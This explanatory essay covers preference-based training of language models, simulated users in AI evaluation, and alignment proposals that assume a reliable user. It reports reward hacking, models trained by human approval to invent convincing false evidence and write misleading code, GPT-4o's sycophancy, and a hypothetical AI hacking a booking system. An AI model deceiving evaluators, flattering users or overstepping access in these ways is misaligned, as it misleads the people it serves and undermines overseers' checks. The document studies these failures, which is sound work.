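Two years later, an OpenAI team applied the method to GPT-2, a language model, in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019). People now compared pieces of text instead of clips. The agent was a model that could already write, and the researchers didn't want it to forget how. They therefore subtracted a penalty from the reward model's score, *r*:

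R = r − β × ln(p_new / p_old)

Here p_new and p_old are the probabilities that the new model and the original assign to the same text, and β sets the strength of the penalty. If β is 0.1 and the new model is 1,000 times as likely as the original to write a sentence, the penalty is 0.1 × ln(1,000) ≈ 0.69. Without the penalty, training would have produced incoherent text that still scored highly. The penalty also keeps the model's output similar to the text used to train the reward model.

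With 5,000 comparisons, the model learned to continue stories cheerfully, and raters preferred its text to the original model's 88 per cent of the time. Summaries were harder. After 60,000 comparisons, the model had mostly learned to copy whole sentences, which it did 98 per cent of the time for news articles and 71 per cent of the time for Reddit posts. Raters preferred its news summaries to human-written ones 84 per cent of the time, but they liked a program that copied the first three sentences of the article even more.

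Ziegler and colleagues had told the raters to penalize inaccuracy but had not told them to penalize copying. They suspected that some raters mainly looked for copied sentences as a quick way to check accuracy. The model was more accurate than its rivals, but it was not the summarizer the researchers wanted.

For *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020), OpenAI worked much more closely with its raters, answering their questions in a chat room and checking their judgements. The raters then agreed with the researchers 77 per cent of the time, about as often as the researchers agreed with one another. People preferred the resulting model's summaries to the human-written ones 61 per cent of the time, against 43 per cent for a model ten times its size trained only to imitate human summaries.

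Stiennon and colleagues also tested the effect of optimizing too strongly for the reward model's score. As they weakened the penalty for drifting from the starting model, the summaries first improved and then got worse, until the reward model gave its highest scores to the summaries people liked least. This was another case of reward hacking, this time with a learned reward instead of a game's score.

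*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) extended the method from summaries to almost anything OpenAI's customers asked for. The result was InstructGPT, a version of the large language model GPT-3. About 40 contractors wrote example responses and ranked responses the model generated.

| | Games and robots, 2017 | InstructGPT, 2022 |
|---|---|---|
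| Starting point | An untrained agent | GPT-3, after it had learned to imitate example responses |
| What people compared | Two short clips | Four to nine written responses |
| Reward model | Fitted to people's choices | Fitted to people's choices with the same formula |
| Timing of feedback | Throughout training | Mostly on responses from before reinforcement learning |
| Penalty for drifting | None | Yes |
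| Protection of other skills | None | Some of GPT-3's original kind of training text, mixed in |

The last addition was necessary because training on preferences had made the model worse at some standard language tests. OpenAI again used PPO for the reinforcement learning.

Raters preferred the responses of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters (adjustable weights) to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. In 85 per cent of comparisons, they preferred the full-sized InstructGPT to GPT-3. When a task required the model to use only the information in front of it, InstructGPT made things up 21 per cent of the time, compared with 41 per cent for GPT-3. Contractors who had not supplied any training data had similar preferences, so the result didn't just reflect the tastes of those who had.

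The method transferred unusually directly from Atari to language, because it only needs a person to choose between two things, whether they are clips or paragraphs. Language was even easier in one respect. InstructGPT received its reward after a single response, whereas an Atari agent's moves affect the situations it faces later. GPT-3 also supplied most of the skill, and without large language models the method might have remained limited to tasks such as teaching simulated robots to do backflips. Training the full-sized InstructGPT took less than 2 per cent as much computation as training GPT-3, which suggests that people's choices mainly brought out abilities the model already had.

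Ouyang and colleagues openly described whose preferences they had used. The contractors disagreed on about 27 per cent of comparisons and followed instructions written by the researchers, and the customers who supplied the prompts were not typical of the public. For the training data, the researchers told the contractors to put helpfulness to the user ahead of truth and the avoidance of harm. When asked why it is important to eat socks after meditating, InstructGPT offered several theories without challenging the premise.

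### Errors that don't average out

The 2017 formula allows for raters who make random mistakes. Collecting enough comparisons cancels out these mistakes, but not mistakes that all go in the same direction. Suppose raters choose a persuasive wrong answer over a dull correct one 73 per cent of the time. The reward model fits their choices best if it scores the wrong answer one point higher, and more comparisons only make the estimate of that gap more precise.

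In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (reinforcement learning from human feedback), Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether this happens in practice. They trained one small language model to answer questions about long passages and another to write programs. People then had three minutes to judge whether each answer was correct, or ten minutes for each program. The researchers already knew the right answers and paid people more when they judged correctly.

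| Task and source of the reward | Change in approval (percentage points) | Wrong answers accepted before training | Wrong answers accepted after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, ratings of similar answers | +6.0 | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, general ratings of chatbots | +9.4 | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, two simple tests | +14.3 | 29.6% | 47.9% |

After training, the answers were hardly more likely to be correct, but people approved of them more often. The question-answering model had learned to argue more consistently for wrong answers and to invent more convincing evidence, such as quotations full of statistics. The programming model wrote code that was harder to read, so people had to rely on running a few tests, which its faulty programs often passed. Its reward came from two easy tests that imitated how people check code, not directly from people.

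When the researchers rewarded the models for real correctness instead, the answers improved and misled people far less often, which suggests that the reward was the cause. The models were small and the time limits strict, so the rates may be quite different for today's models and for experts with several hours to check an answer, though many people who press a thumbs-up button take less than three minutes.

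Wen and colleagues also tested a detector that had worked almost perfectly on a model other researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed code. The detector did little better than guessing on their own programming model, whose fault was harder to detect because the model had learned to mislead people without anyone intending it.

Like the simulated hand, the models produced something that looked right to the people judging it. Anca Dragan, who works on AI safety at Google DeepMind, gave a similar example in a talk, *Implications of Human Model Misspecification for Alignment* (Dragan, 2024). A user asks an AI to book a table at a full restaurant. The AI hacks the booking system and replaces another customer's name with the user's. The user sees the reservation and gives a thumbs-up. The user has no cue like the white lines to reveal the problem, unless somebody thinks to check what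 happened to the other customer.

### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, and began withdrawing it three days later. The new version was sycophantic: it told users what they wanted to hear. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says that, besides flattering users, it validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT every week, according to OpenAI's first statement on the problem, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

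The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this change and several others, each of which had looked beneficial alone, together weakened the main reward that had been limiting sycophancy. It also suspects that ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations sometimes made the sycophancy worse.

OpenAI's usual checks missed the model's sycophancy. The automated tests generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update liked it. Some expert testers said the model felt "slightly off", but OpenAI had no pre-launch test for sycophancy, so it followed the users' feedback and launched the update. It later called this the wrong decision. Users' approval had helped cause the sycophancy, so it was a poor way to detect the problem.

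OpenAI's guidelines for its models already discouraged sycophancy. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, told Fortune (2025) that it was concerning to see the company deploy a model whose goals so clearly differed from the goals the company wanted. OpenAI promised to test for sycophancy before future launches and to let concerns about a model's behaviour block a release even when users rated the model well.

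The failure seen with the simulated hand had therefore recurred in a product with hundreds of millions of users. The 2017 researchers had described the general problem, which is that the method is only as good as the evaluator's sense of what looks correct. But the remedy did not transfer. A second camera could have revealed the hand's failure, whereas a user who asks for advice about a quarrel has only their own view of it and may enjoy the bad advice.

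A study published in *Science* in March 2026 measured sycophancy in 11 AI models. Lee (2026) reports in *AI 아첨이란 무엇인가*, a Korean article about the research, that the researchers gave the models about 2,000 stories from Reddit in which most commenters had judged the writer to be in the wrong. The models took the writer's side 51 per cent of the time. In experiments with 2,405 people, a single conversation with a sycophantic AI made participants more certain they were right and less willing to apologize. They also trusted that AI more and were more willing to use it again, so their ratings would have rewarded its sycophancy.

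### Where sycophancy comes from and what reduces it

Sycophancy also has causes other than human approval. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) measured it at each stage of training in three models whose developers had published the intermediate versions. The three tests were whether a model abandons a correct answer when the user objects, whether it agrees with the user's stated opinions, and whether it takes the user's side in personal matters. The table shows the average of the three scores, in per cent.

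| Model | Trained only to continue text | After imitating example responses | After preference training | As released |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM3 3B | 59.5 | 73.9 | 71.3 | 69.6 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 67.6 | 74.7 | 77.8 | 82.7 |
| Tülu 3 8B | 59.5 | 70.1 | 70.3 | 71.1 |

Most of the sycophancy was present before preference training, which raised the score in only four of the nine comparisons, by 4.2 points on average. The larger rise in OLMo's score came from a later stage that rewarded answers a program could check.

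These results don't rule out human approval as a cause of GPT-4o's sycophancy. The three small models learned from comparisons without a separate reward model, and none of them had a reward built from its own users' thumbs-up ratings. Developers also often train models to imitate responses from existing models, so some of the sycophancy in the second column may have come from the preference training of those earlier models.

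In *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) tested 13 versions of models from five families and found that the term "sycophancy" covers two different behaviours. Even models trained only to continue text shifted towards an answer that someone suggested in the question, and they shifted further for a professor than for an unreliable source. But these models largely kept their answer when the user replied "Are you sure? I don't think that's right", while every model with further training gave way more often. If the user also named a different answer, most of the further-trained models abandoned answers they had been sure of almost as readily as guesses.

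Since the causes are mixed, no single remedy is likely to be enough. Yang and colleagues recommend starting with the choice of training text and example responses. Preference training can also help. In two of their three models, it reduced how often the model abandoned a correct answer, by more than five points each. *This Is a Good Paper, Right?* (2026), a study of 106 models, cites a report of a training reward aimed specifically at sycophancy after the GPT-4o update was withdrawn. *SyPS* (2026) found that models tend to be more sycophantic when users seek validation or apply emotional pressure, and less so when the prompt warns against sycophancy or presents the other side.

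*Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (2026) warns that a model trained to resist users may also resist them when they are right. A test that counts only how often the model gives way would record this as an improvement. To detect the problem, the test has to include users who correct the model's real mistakes, and someone has to know which corrections are right.

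## Simulated users in place of real people

To test whether a chatbot gives in too easily, developers need users who object, and recruiting real ones is slow and expensive. Researchers have long avoided doing so by leaving users out or replacing them with something simpler. In the 1970s they tested a medical program on written case summaries. Later they trained telephone systems with programs that simulated callers, and now they use language models to simulate customers when testing other language models.

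### MYCIN without the doctor

MYCIN, developed at Stanford University in the 1970s, advised doctors on which antibiotics to give for severe infections. It was an expert system, a program that applies rules collected from specialists, and it eventually had about 450 rules. It worked backwards from the goal of choosing a treatment, which required identifying the likely organisms. It searched for rules that led to a conclusion about an organism and checked their conditions. If no rule could settle a condition, it prompted the doctor for the answer.

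*An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice* (Yu, Fagan and colleagues, 1979) tested the program on ten difficult cases of meningitis. MYCIN, seven Stanford doctors and a medical student each prescribed treatment from the same written summaries, and the researchers added the treatment each patient had actually received. Eight experts from other institutions then rated all 100 prescriptions without knowing who had written each one, or that one of the prescribers was a computer program.

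| Prescriber | Ratings of "acceptable" or better (of 80) | Cases where most experts approved (of 10) | Cases where the treatment missed a treatable infection |
|---|---|---|---|
| MYCIN | 52 | 7 | 0 |
| Five Stanford specialists | 34 to 50 | 3 to 5 | 0 or 1 each |
| Postdoctoral fellow | 48 | 5 | 1 |
| Treatment actually given | 46 | 7 | 0 |
| Resident | 36 | 3 | 1 |
| Medical student | 24 | 1 | 3 |

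Ten cases are too few to rank MYCIN above the best specialists, but its advice was about as good as theirs. The experiment compared medical judgement fairly. It did not test a doctor using MYCIN, because the program worked from a detailed summary that somebody had already compiled.

MYCIN's developers intended to try it on hospital wards but never did, and they stopped work on its rules for infectious diseases in 1978. *Major Lessons from This Work*, the last chapter of their book about the project, gives several reasons, some of which had little to do with users. The computers that could run MYCIN were expensive, its medical coverage was narrow, and after three years only the agencies interested in AI kept funding the project.

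But doctors also had good reasons not to want MYCIN. A consultation meant typing answers to 50 or 60 questions, some about laboratory results already stored on other computers in the same building. A doctor who knew the crucial fact could not enter it until the program reached that question. Telephoning a specialist was easier. The doctors at Stanford's teaching hospital may not have needed help with antibiotics, and the developers seldom met the doctors elsewhere who did. The developers had expected the world to adopt a program that performed well on an important problem, and they later called this naive.

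They also acknowledged that MYCIN assumed "a cooperative and knowledgeable user". As a mischievous test, John McCarthy told the program that a sample of amniotic fluid came from a male patient, and MYCIN accepted this.

MYCIN's method transferred much better than the program did. The developers removed the medical rules and used the remaining software, EMYCIN, to build advisers for electronics, tax and other areas of medicine. For a later program, ONCOCIN, they chose a medical task partly because the doctors involved already recorded patients' details on a standard form. In one version, the doctor proposed a treatment and the program interrupted only if it had a much better one. Some doctors were willing to use ONCOCIN, which suggests that the developers had learned something from MYCIN that they could not have learned from its blinded evaluation.

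Schank (1991), in *Where's the AI?*, argued that leaving toy domains would force software designers to face the idiosyncrasies of their users. He had learned this partly from a program that summarized news stories. His company turned the idea into ATRANS, which read messages about money transfers between banks. Schank estimated that making it work took about thirty person-years on top of the original research, much of it spent on details such as how people abbreviate bank names. He concluded that real users and their needs had to be part of the original design. MYCIN is better evidence for this conclusion than ATRANS, which mostly shows how much detail a real task contains. MYCIN already had the necessary medical knowledge and still didn't suit its intended users.

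### Simulated callers

Dialogue researchers wanted a program to learn how to hold a conversation, so it needed a user to talk to. Their systems booked flights by telephone and had to decide what to ask, how many things to ask at once, and when to check that they had heard correctly. Reinforcement learning could find a good strategy, but it needed far more calls than anyone had recorded.

Schatzmann, Stuttle and colleagues, in *Effects of the User Model on Simulation-Based Learning of Dialogue Strategies*, had 697 recorded calls from 97 people, and their learning program needed 100,000. Even a simple booking with four facts (the two cities, the date and the time) gave the system 81 possible states and 256 possible actions. They therefore trained it on simulated callers. The simplest kind, called a bigram model, works like this:

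1. Reduce every recorded utterance to its meaning. "I want to go to London" becomes "provides information: destination, London".
2. Count how often each kind of reply followed each action by the system.
3. When the system in training takes an action, choose a reply at random in proportion to those counts.
4. Take away one point for each action by the system, and give it 20 points when it has obtained and confirmed all four facts.

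Suppose the recorded systems asked for a destination 200 times, and callers named a city 150 times, named a city and a date 30 times, and said nothing usable 20 times. The simulated caller gives these replies 75, 15 and 10 per cent of the time. It has no memory or goal, so it may ask for London and then for Paris. The second simulator in the experiment, the Levin model, had separate probabilities for answering the question and for volunteering extra facts. The third, the Pietquin model, also had a goal, a simple memory and a level of satisfaction.

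At the time, researchers usually tested a strategy on the same simulated caller that had trained it. On that test, all three strategies beat the handwritten systems that had taken the recorded calls. The bigram strategy scored 129.9, compared with 108.2 for the best handwritten system. But when Schatzmann and colleagues tested the bigram strategy on the Pietquin caller, its score fell to 62.9.

The bigram strategy often repeated what it had understood, such as "flying to London", and waited. Callers in the recordings had sometimes spoken after a statement like this, so the bigram caller did too, and the system could collect another fact. The other simulated callers rarely replied to a correct statement that asked them nothing, so the strategy wasted many turns. The reverse test did not reveal this weakness, because all three strategies did about equally well with the bigram caller. A poor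 simulated user can therefore make a bad system look as good as a better one.

Testing on a different simulator exposed this fault but could not expose one that all the simulators shared. None of the simulated callers became harder to understand when the system asked for too much. Every learned strategy opened by asking for all four facts at once, and on average the learned strategies requested more than 90 per cent of the missing facts at each step, compared with 24 to 43 per cent for the handwritten systems. Real callers would probably have given muddled answers or hung up. Schatzmann and colleagues suspected that the simulated callers' excessive cooperation explained part of the high scores.

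They also checked whether recorded calls that resembled a learned strategy had gone better than others. The correlation was positive but weak, at 0.28 for the Pietquin strategy and 0.16 for the bigram one. This check was also inconclusive, because no recorded system had used the learned strategies. Other researchers built simulators from conversations in which a hidden person played the computer. Rieser and Lemon point out in *Learning and Evaluation of Dialogue Strategies for New Applications* that earlier simulators of this sort still contained many handwritten parts, so it was hard to tell whether a strategy had succeeded because of the data.

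### Chatbots and medical advice

Forty-five years after MYCIN's evaluation, chatbots could discuss almost any illness in ordinary language, and patients rather than doctors were asking them for advice. Andrew Bean and colleagues at the University of Oxford tested how well this worked in *Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions*, released as a preprint in 2025 and published in *Nature Medicine* in February 2026.

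Doctors wrote ten detailed medical scenarios. University of Oxford's *New study warns of risks in AI chatbots giving medical advice* (2026) mentions a young man who develops a severe headache after a night out and a new mother who is constantly breathless and exhausted. Almost 1,300 people in the UK had to identify what might be wrong and decide what to do, such as seeing a family doctor or going to hospital. The researchers randomly assigned each person to use GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, or to a control group. The control group could use any other resource, and most used a search engine, according to Scimex's *Medical decision-making not improved by AI chatbots*. The researchers also gave the scenarios directly to the three models.

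| Who assessed the scenario | Identified a relevant condition | Chose the right action |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbots alone | 95% | 56% |
| People using the chatbots | Under 35% | About 44% |
| People using other sources | Over 40% | No worse than the chatbot users |

Science News' *Real-world medical questions stump AI chatbots* gives the figures for the chatbots and the control group's figure for conditions. The control group's lead in identifying conditions was statistically significant, according to Adam Mahdi, the senior researcher. The models' own advice on what to do was right only 56 per cent of the time, so users were not solely responsible for the poor choices. But the models' success at identifying the condition fell by nearly two-thirds when a person had to describe the problem and use the answer.

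Bean and colleagues also had a language model play the patient. Neither these simulated conversations nor standard tests of medical knowledge predicted how badly people would do.

Both the people and the models contributed to the failed exchanges. People often didn't know which details mattered and gave them a few at a time, and irrelevant or partial information could mislead the models. Two volunteers with the same scenario, bleeding around the brain, told GPT-4o about a headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light. One wrote that the headache was the worst ever and had come on suddenly, and the model correctly advised getting help immediately. The other called it a "terrible headache", and the model suggested that it might be a migraine and recommended rest in a dark room. The models also mixed good and bad suggestions in the same reply, and people struggled to tell them apart. Some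 participants ignored a correct diagnosis.

MYCIN's long list of questions irritated doctors, but it meant that the user didn't need to know what was relevant. A chatbot lets people say whatever they like, as MYCIN's doctors had wanted, but its advice then depends on what they choose to mention. A model that asked whether the headache had started suddenly might have given both volunteers the same advice.

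The three models date from 2024, and newer ones may ask better questions. The volunteers were also acting out a written scenario. Someone with the actual headache would know more about how it felt, but would also be frightened and in pain, and would have no text to consult. The size of the effect could therefore be quite different for today's patients. Better medical knowledge alone would probably not remove the effect, since the models already identified 95 per cent of the conditions.

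### Language models as customers

Developers of AI agents now often test them on users played by language models. A widely used benchmark, τ-bench, has 115 tasks for an online shop and 50 for an airline. In each task, a language model plays a customer with instructions such as to return one item and exchange another. The agent has to follow the company's rules and use its database. A program then checks whether the database ended up in the correct state.

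Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Simulation*, first changed only the model that played the customer. The agent, GPT-4o, succeeded at 67.0 per cent of the shop tasks with one customer model and 75.9 per cent with another. They then replaced the simulated customer with people from the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria on 18 tasks. There were three tasks at each of six levels of difficulty, from those the agent had failed in all five simulated attempts to those it had completed in all five.

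Because of how the tasks were chosen, the simulated success rate averaged exactly 50 per cent. With American participants the agent succeeded 45.2 per cent of the time. The two averages are close partly because errors in opposite directions cancelled out. On tasks the agent had always failed in simulation, it succeeded with people 30.8 per cent of the time, and on tasks where it had succeeded 60 per cent of the time in simulation, it succeeded with people only 39.0 per cent of the time. Some of the gap on the hardest tasks is probably chance, since an agent that succeeds a fifth of the time will still fail five times in a row in about one case in three.

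The agent's success rate also differed between groups of people. The agent succeeded 50.6 per cent of the time with white speakers of standard American English, almost exactly the simulated rate, but 39.4 per cent of the time with speakers of African American Vernacular English. Among people aged 55 and over, the rates were 52.1 per cent for the first group and 33.4 per cent for the second. A developer relying on the simulation would have had a good estimate for the first group but no sign that the agent did worse with the second. The success rates in India, Kenya and Nigeria did not differ significantly from one another.

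In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) compared 31 simulated customers with 451 people on all 165 tasks, using GPT-5.2 as the agent. The agent succeeded 63.6 per cent of the time with people and did better with most general-purpose models playing the customer, up to 77.8 per cent. The simulated customers tended to give every detail at the start, stay polite and quietly try something else when the agent made a mistake. The table compares people with GPT-4o in the role of customer.

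| Share of the customer's messages that were | People | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Short | 29.0% | 1.0% |
| Polite | 15.3% | 49.0% |
| Uncertain | 7.3% | 14.6% |
| A change of approach | 8.4% | 19.1% |

Yet GPT-4o predicted the agent's results better than the other 15 models in the paper's main comparison. Zhou and colleagues sorted the tasks into five levels of difficulty and measured the average gap between the agent's success rate with the simulated customer and its success rate with people. For GPT-4o the gap was 9.6 percentage points, slightly more than the 8.1 points between two groups of people. GPT-5.1's reactions to problems were much more like people's, but its gap was 17.2 points. When the researchers instructed GPT-5 mini to behave more like the people in the study, some of its habits became more human but its predictions got worse.

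A simulated user can therefore do well at either predicting results or behaving like a person without doing well at the other. In a 2025 study that Zhou and colleagues cite, Yao Dou and others found that simulated users matched people's ratings of AI assistants more closely when given profiles of individual users. That study covered conversations such as mathematics tutoring, where the assistant doesn't operate a company's database.

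Zhou and colleagues had people try only one agent, so despite GPT-4o's success, their results can't show whether it would have picked the better of two. This matters to developers, who mostly use these tests to choose between agents. The automatic score was also doubtful. People considered the task successful in 70.6 per cent of the conversations that the scoring program marked as failures, and failed or only partly successful in a third of those it marked as successes. Simulated customers were no substitute for people's opinions, because GPT-5.1 gave the agent much higher ratings than people did for being human-like and for willingness to use it again.

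### When a simulated user is good enough

The synthetic raters in the 2017 preference experiments were adequate because the researchers were testing a learning algorithm and already knew the score each rater was supposed to prefer. A simulated customer can be adequate for similar reasons when the user only has to state a goal and supply a few facts. Zhou and colleagues recommend comparing many agents in simulation, then having people try a smaller set of easy and hard tasks to see whether the ranking holds. This is much cheaper than using people throughout, and developers can still find out if their simulation is wrong.

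Training requires a better simulated user than testing does. An overly patient simulated caller makes a test score too high, but a system trained with that caller learns to exploit its patience, as with the flight-booking strategies that asked for everything at once. The system then behaves the same way with real people.

Simulation is least reliable when the main difficulty is what the user knows or notices. A language model playing a patient was probably trained on text saying that a sudden, severe headache is an emergency, so it is likely to mention the suddenness. *VeriSim* (2026) tries to make simulated patients vaguer by adding communication problems, much as roboticists add noise to a simulator to cross the reality gap. Its human evaluators rated the patients' realism at 4.05 out of 5. But *VERA-MH* (2026), a paper on a safety test for mental health chatbots, warns that nobody has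 a standard for judging such realism. Clinicians who rate it may be thinking of therapy sessions, where people talk much less directly than they do to chatbots.

Even a convincing simulated patient has only the confusions that its designers included or that the model happens to produce. When a robot falls over, its designers can see that the simulator was wrong. But the volunteer who wrote "terrible headache" received a calm and plausible answer, and a developer could not have seen from the conversation that it had failed. The researchers knew only because they had written the scenario and could compare the advice with the right answer.

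## Alignment proposals that assume a safe user

An AI that learns its goals from a person has no answer sheet like the one the Oxford researchers used to check medical advice. If the person approves of a bad outcome, the AI learns to produce more of it. Several well-known plans for aligning AI nevertheless assume a safe user, who doesn't misuse the AI and whose judgement stays reliable in every situation the AI may bring about.

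### The 2018 exchange

*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) sets out a DeepMind research plan for building agents that do what their users intend. The plan was to extend reward modelling, which had used human feedback to teach a simulated robot to do backflips. The paper considers only "aligning a single agent to a single user" and leaves aside whose preferences an AI should serve, how to weigh one user's preferences against another's, and when an AI should disobey.

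*New safety research agenda* (Vika, 2018) announced the plan on the forum LessWrong, and Wei Dai raised a problem in the comments: we only know that people are safe in a narrow range of conditions. A very intelligent AI pursuing reward might change its user's surroundings quickly and drastically. Wei Dai thought it very likely that the user would then become unsafe, much as an image classifier trained on daytime photographs can fail on ones taken at night.

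Jan Leike called the user's own alignment "an obviously important problem". He wrote that a person who supervises an AI has to be aligned too, or at least has to notice when their judgement is unreliable and ask for help. DeepMind was thinking about the problem, but it was outside the scope of the paper, which concentrated on one agent and one user because the team thought this was the hardest technical part of alignment.

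Wei Dai didn't think the problem could be separated so cleanly. Some ways of dealing with unreliable people might belong inside the design of a single agent for a single user. It was also hard to define "aligned to the user" without saying what the agent should do when the user's judgement fails.

Wei Dai, a critic of Leike's position, then restated it in the best form available. In this version, nobody yet knew how to align an agent even with a user assumed to be safe, and solving this easier problem might build the intellectual tools for the full one, or at least be good practice. Dai wrote that anyone who took this position should state clearly which problems would remain after success, so that alignment would not look easier than it is. Nobody in the thread went on to defend the restated position.

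Leike had called the single-user problem the hardest part, and Wei Dai called it the easier problem. Both can be right, because the single-user problem can be easier than the whole problem and still contain most of its difficulty. If it does, starting there makes sense whether or not the tools also work on the whole problem.

### How a reliable user becomes unreliable

Wei Dai described the danger more fully in two posts from around the same time. An AI with good intentions could do the damage by accident. It might give people power faster than their moral ideas can develop, or offer them entertainment they can't resist. While trying to find out what someone most wants, it might in effect search for the inputs on which that person's values give the wrong answer. It might also produce a moral argument that is extremely persuasive but wrong.

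Other people's AIs might do the same damage on purpose. The attacker has an advantage because it can easily test whether manipulation has worked, by checking whether the target has adopted the new belief. A defending AI needs to distinguish manipulation from useful information, and nobody has a comparable test for that.

One of Wei Dai's examples shows how quickly ordinary moral intuition becomes inadequate. A person playing a computer game discovers that it has accidentally evolved creatures that seem to be conscious. It is unclear whether the player may switch the game off, or whether it matters if they save it first, if they intend to resume it, or if an identical copy is running elsewhere. Refusing to switch anything off is not a safe default either, since it could tie up resources that would do more good in another use.

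Some alignment researchers thought the comparison with a failing classifier was too pessimistic, because people can also reason explicitly, and this has helped them cope with a world very unlike the one they evolved in. Wei Dai agreed that intuition and reasoning can check each other, but pointed out that both can be wrong in the same direction, as happens in cults and conspiracy theories. This check usually works against human persuaders but may not work against a much stronger one.

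### A user who is right about familiar things

In the 2018 thread, Wei Dai illustrated the problem of definition with a user whose values are only partly formed. The user judges a narrow range of options sensibly, but outside that range they sometimes answer "I don't know" and sometimes extrapolate at random. An agent that searches for whatever this user rates highest may settle on an option outside that range, and many people would hesitate to call that agent aligned.

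Wei Dai gave no numbers, but an invented example shows how the problem grows. Suppose the values of familiar options are spread evenly from 0 to 1, and the user judges them correctly. Unfamiliar options are all worth 0, but the user's judgement of each one contains a random error drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The agent picks the option the user would rate highest.

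| Familiar options | Unfamiliar options | Chance that the agent picks an unfamiliar one | Average true worth of its choice | Average worth of the best familiar option |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 1 | 18.5% | 0.74 | 0.90 |
| 90 | 10 | 83% | 0.17 | 0.99 |
| 900 | 100 | over 99.99% | almost 0 | 0.999 |

Only the size of the search changes between rows. The user and the proportion of unfamiliar options stay the same. A familiar option can never score above 1, while each unfamiliar one has a 16 per cent chance of doing so by luck. With 100 unfamiliar options, the chance that none beats the best familiar option is about one in 30 million. The winning option is worth nothing, but its rating averages about 2.5, so the user would be delighted with it.

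It helps surprisingly little if the user often recognizes their own ignorance. If they say "I don't know" to 90 of the 100 unfamiliar options and the agent drops those, one of the other ten still wins 82 per cent of the time.

The agent could avoid the problem by choosing only familiar options, if it could tell which ones were familiar. But this rule would also exclude good unfamiliar options, and the example has none because it makes every unfamiliar option worthless. Leike and colleagues wanted agents that could find solutions like AlphaGo's Move 37 against Lee Sedol, which no human would have recommended and which a rule against unfamiliar moves would have forbidden.

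### What each proposal asks of the person

The stated assumptions of reward modelling are that a system can learn the user's intentions accurately enough from data and that, for many tasks, judging an outcome is easier than producing it. Neither covers a user whose judgement gets worse as the agent acts, but the plan does give the user help with evaluation. In what Leike and colleagues call recursive reward modelling, agents that the user has already trained on easier tasks help evaluate tasks that are too hard for the user to judge alone. Someone training an agent to write a fantasy novel, for example, might have assistants that summarize the plot, check the grammar and assess how the characters develop. Leike and colleagues also list interference with the user's feedback as one way an agent might cheat. This is close to Wei Dai's worry, but they discuss it as a problem of protecting hardware,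 software and data.

*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) describes an assistance game, in which a human and a robot share one reward function. The function contains one or more numbers, θ, that represent what the human wants. The human knows θ from the start, the robot has to infer it, and θ never changes.

In the example, a human and a robot make paperclips and staples. A paperclip is worth θ and a staple 1 − θ. The human first makes two items, and the robot then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Suppose θ is 0.52. A human working alone would make two paperclips. A robot that sees this learns only that θ is above 0.5. If it initially considered every value of θ equally likely, it now estimates 0.75 and makes 90 paperclips, worth 46.8 to the human. If the human instead makes one of each, and the robot understands this as a lesson,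 it makes 50 of each, worth 50. The human therefore does best by teaching the robot, even though one of each is worth slightly less than two paperclips.

This demands a lot of the human, who must know exactly what they want and, in the best solution, also choose actions for what the robot will learn from them. In *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018) found a way to drop the requirement that the human act rationally, but their method depends on the human having full information. In either version, the robot can misread θ but can't change it, so the game can't represent an AI that alters what its user wants.

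Paul Christiano's iterated amplification alternates two steps. Amplification makes an agent more capable, usually by splitting a hard question into smaller ones that copies of the agent answer. Distillation then trains a faster agent to do what the group did. The process has to start with something aligned, normally a person answering small questions, unless someone designs an amplification step that works from any starting point. Each step also has to preserve alignment. Christiano wrote in the 2018 thread that the person isn't essential, and that the process might start from a simple core of well-behaved reasoning instead.

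In later discussion with Wei Dai, Christiano distinguished the overseer, who trains the system, from the user, who later asks it for help. The other proposals tend to merge the two. The overseer might be an engineer at Google, and the user anyone who visits its website. A company can select and train overseers, give them small questions, and use them in ways that tolerate their remaining faults, but it can't replace the users. Wei Dai acknowledged that Christiano's approach at least tried to deal with part of the problem.

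In debate, which Geoffrey Irving, Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed in 2018, two AIs argue for different answers and a person decides who won. The judge doesn't have to know the answer, but must be able to tell which side is right once the argument has narrowed to a small point. Lies must also be harder to defend than the truth. In a similar arrangement that Leike described for reward modelling, one agent proposes a plan, another points out its biggest weakness, and the person judges only how serious that weakness is. A plan should then succeed only if it can survive every objection. Christiano reported that he and Irving expected debate and amplification either both to work or both to fail. A persuasive but wrong argument directly threatens both, but in debate a second AI at least has a reason to expose it.

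Of these proposals, Vanessa Kosoy's delegative reinforcement learning has the most precise assumption about the user. The agent acts alone when it is confident that an action is safe, and otherwise lets a human adviser act. Kosoy's mathematical guarantee requires that the adviser never make an irreversible mistake (a "trap") and have at least a small chance of taking the best action. Kosoy told Wei Dai that her framework could treat failures of human judgement as "corrupt states" for the agent to avoid, but that a lot of work remained.

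These proposals rely on people with quite different strengths. The assistance game requires someone who knows their own values, debate requires someone who judges small points fairly, and delegative learning requires someone who avoids disasters. Evidence that people are weak in one of these areas doesn't automatically count against a proposal that relies on another.

### Training that finds the vulnerable users

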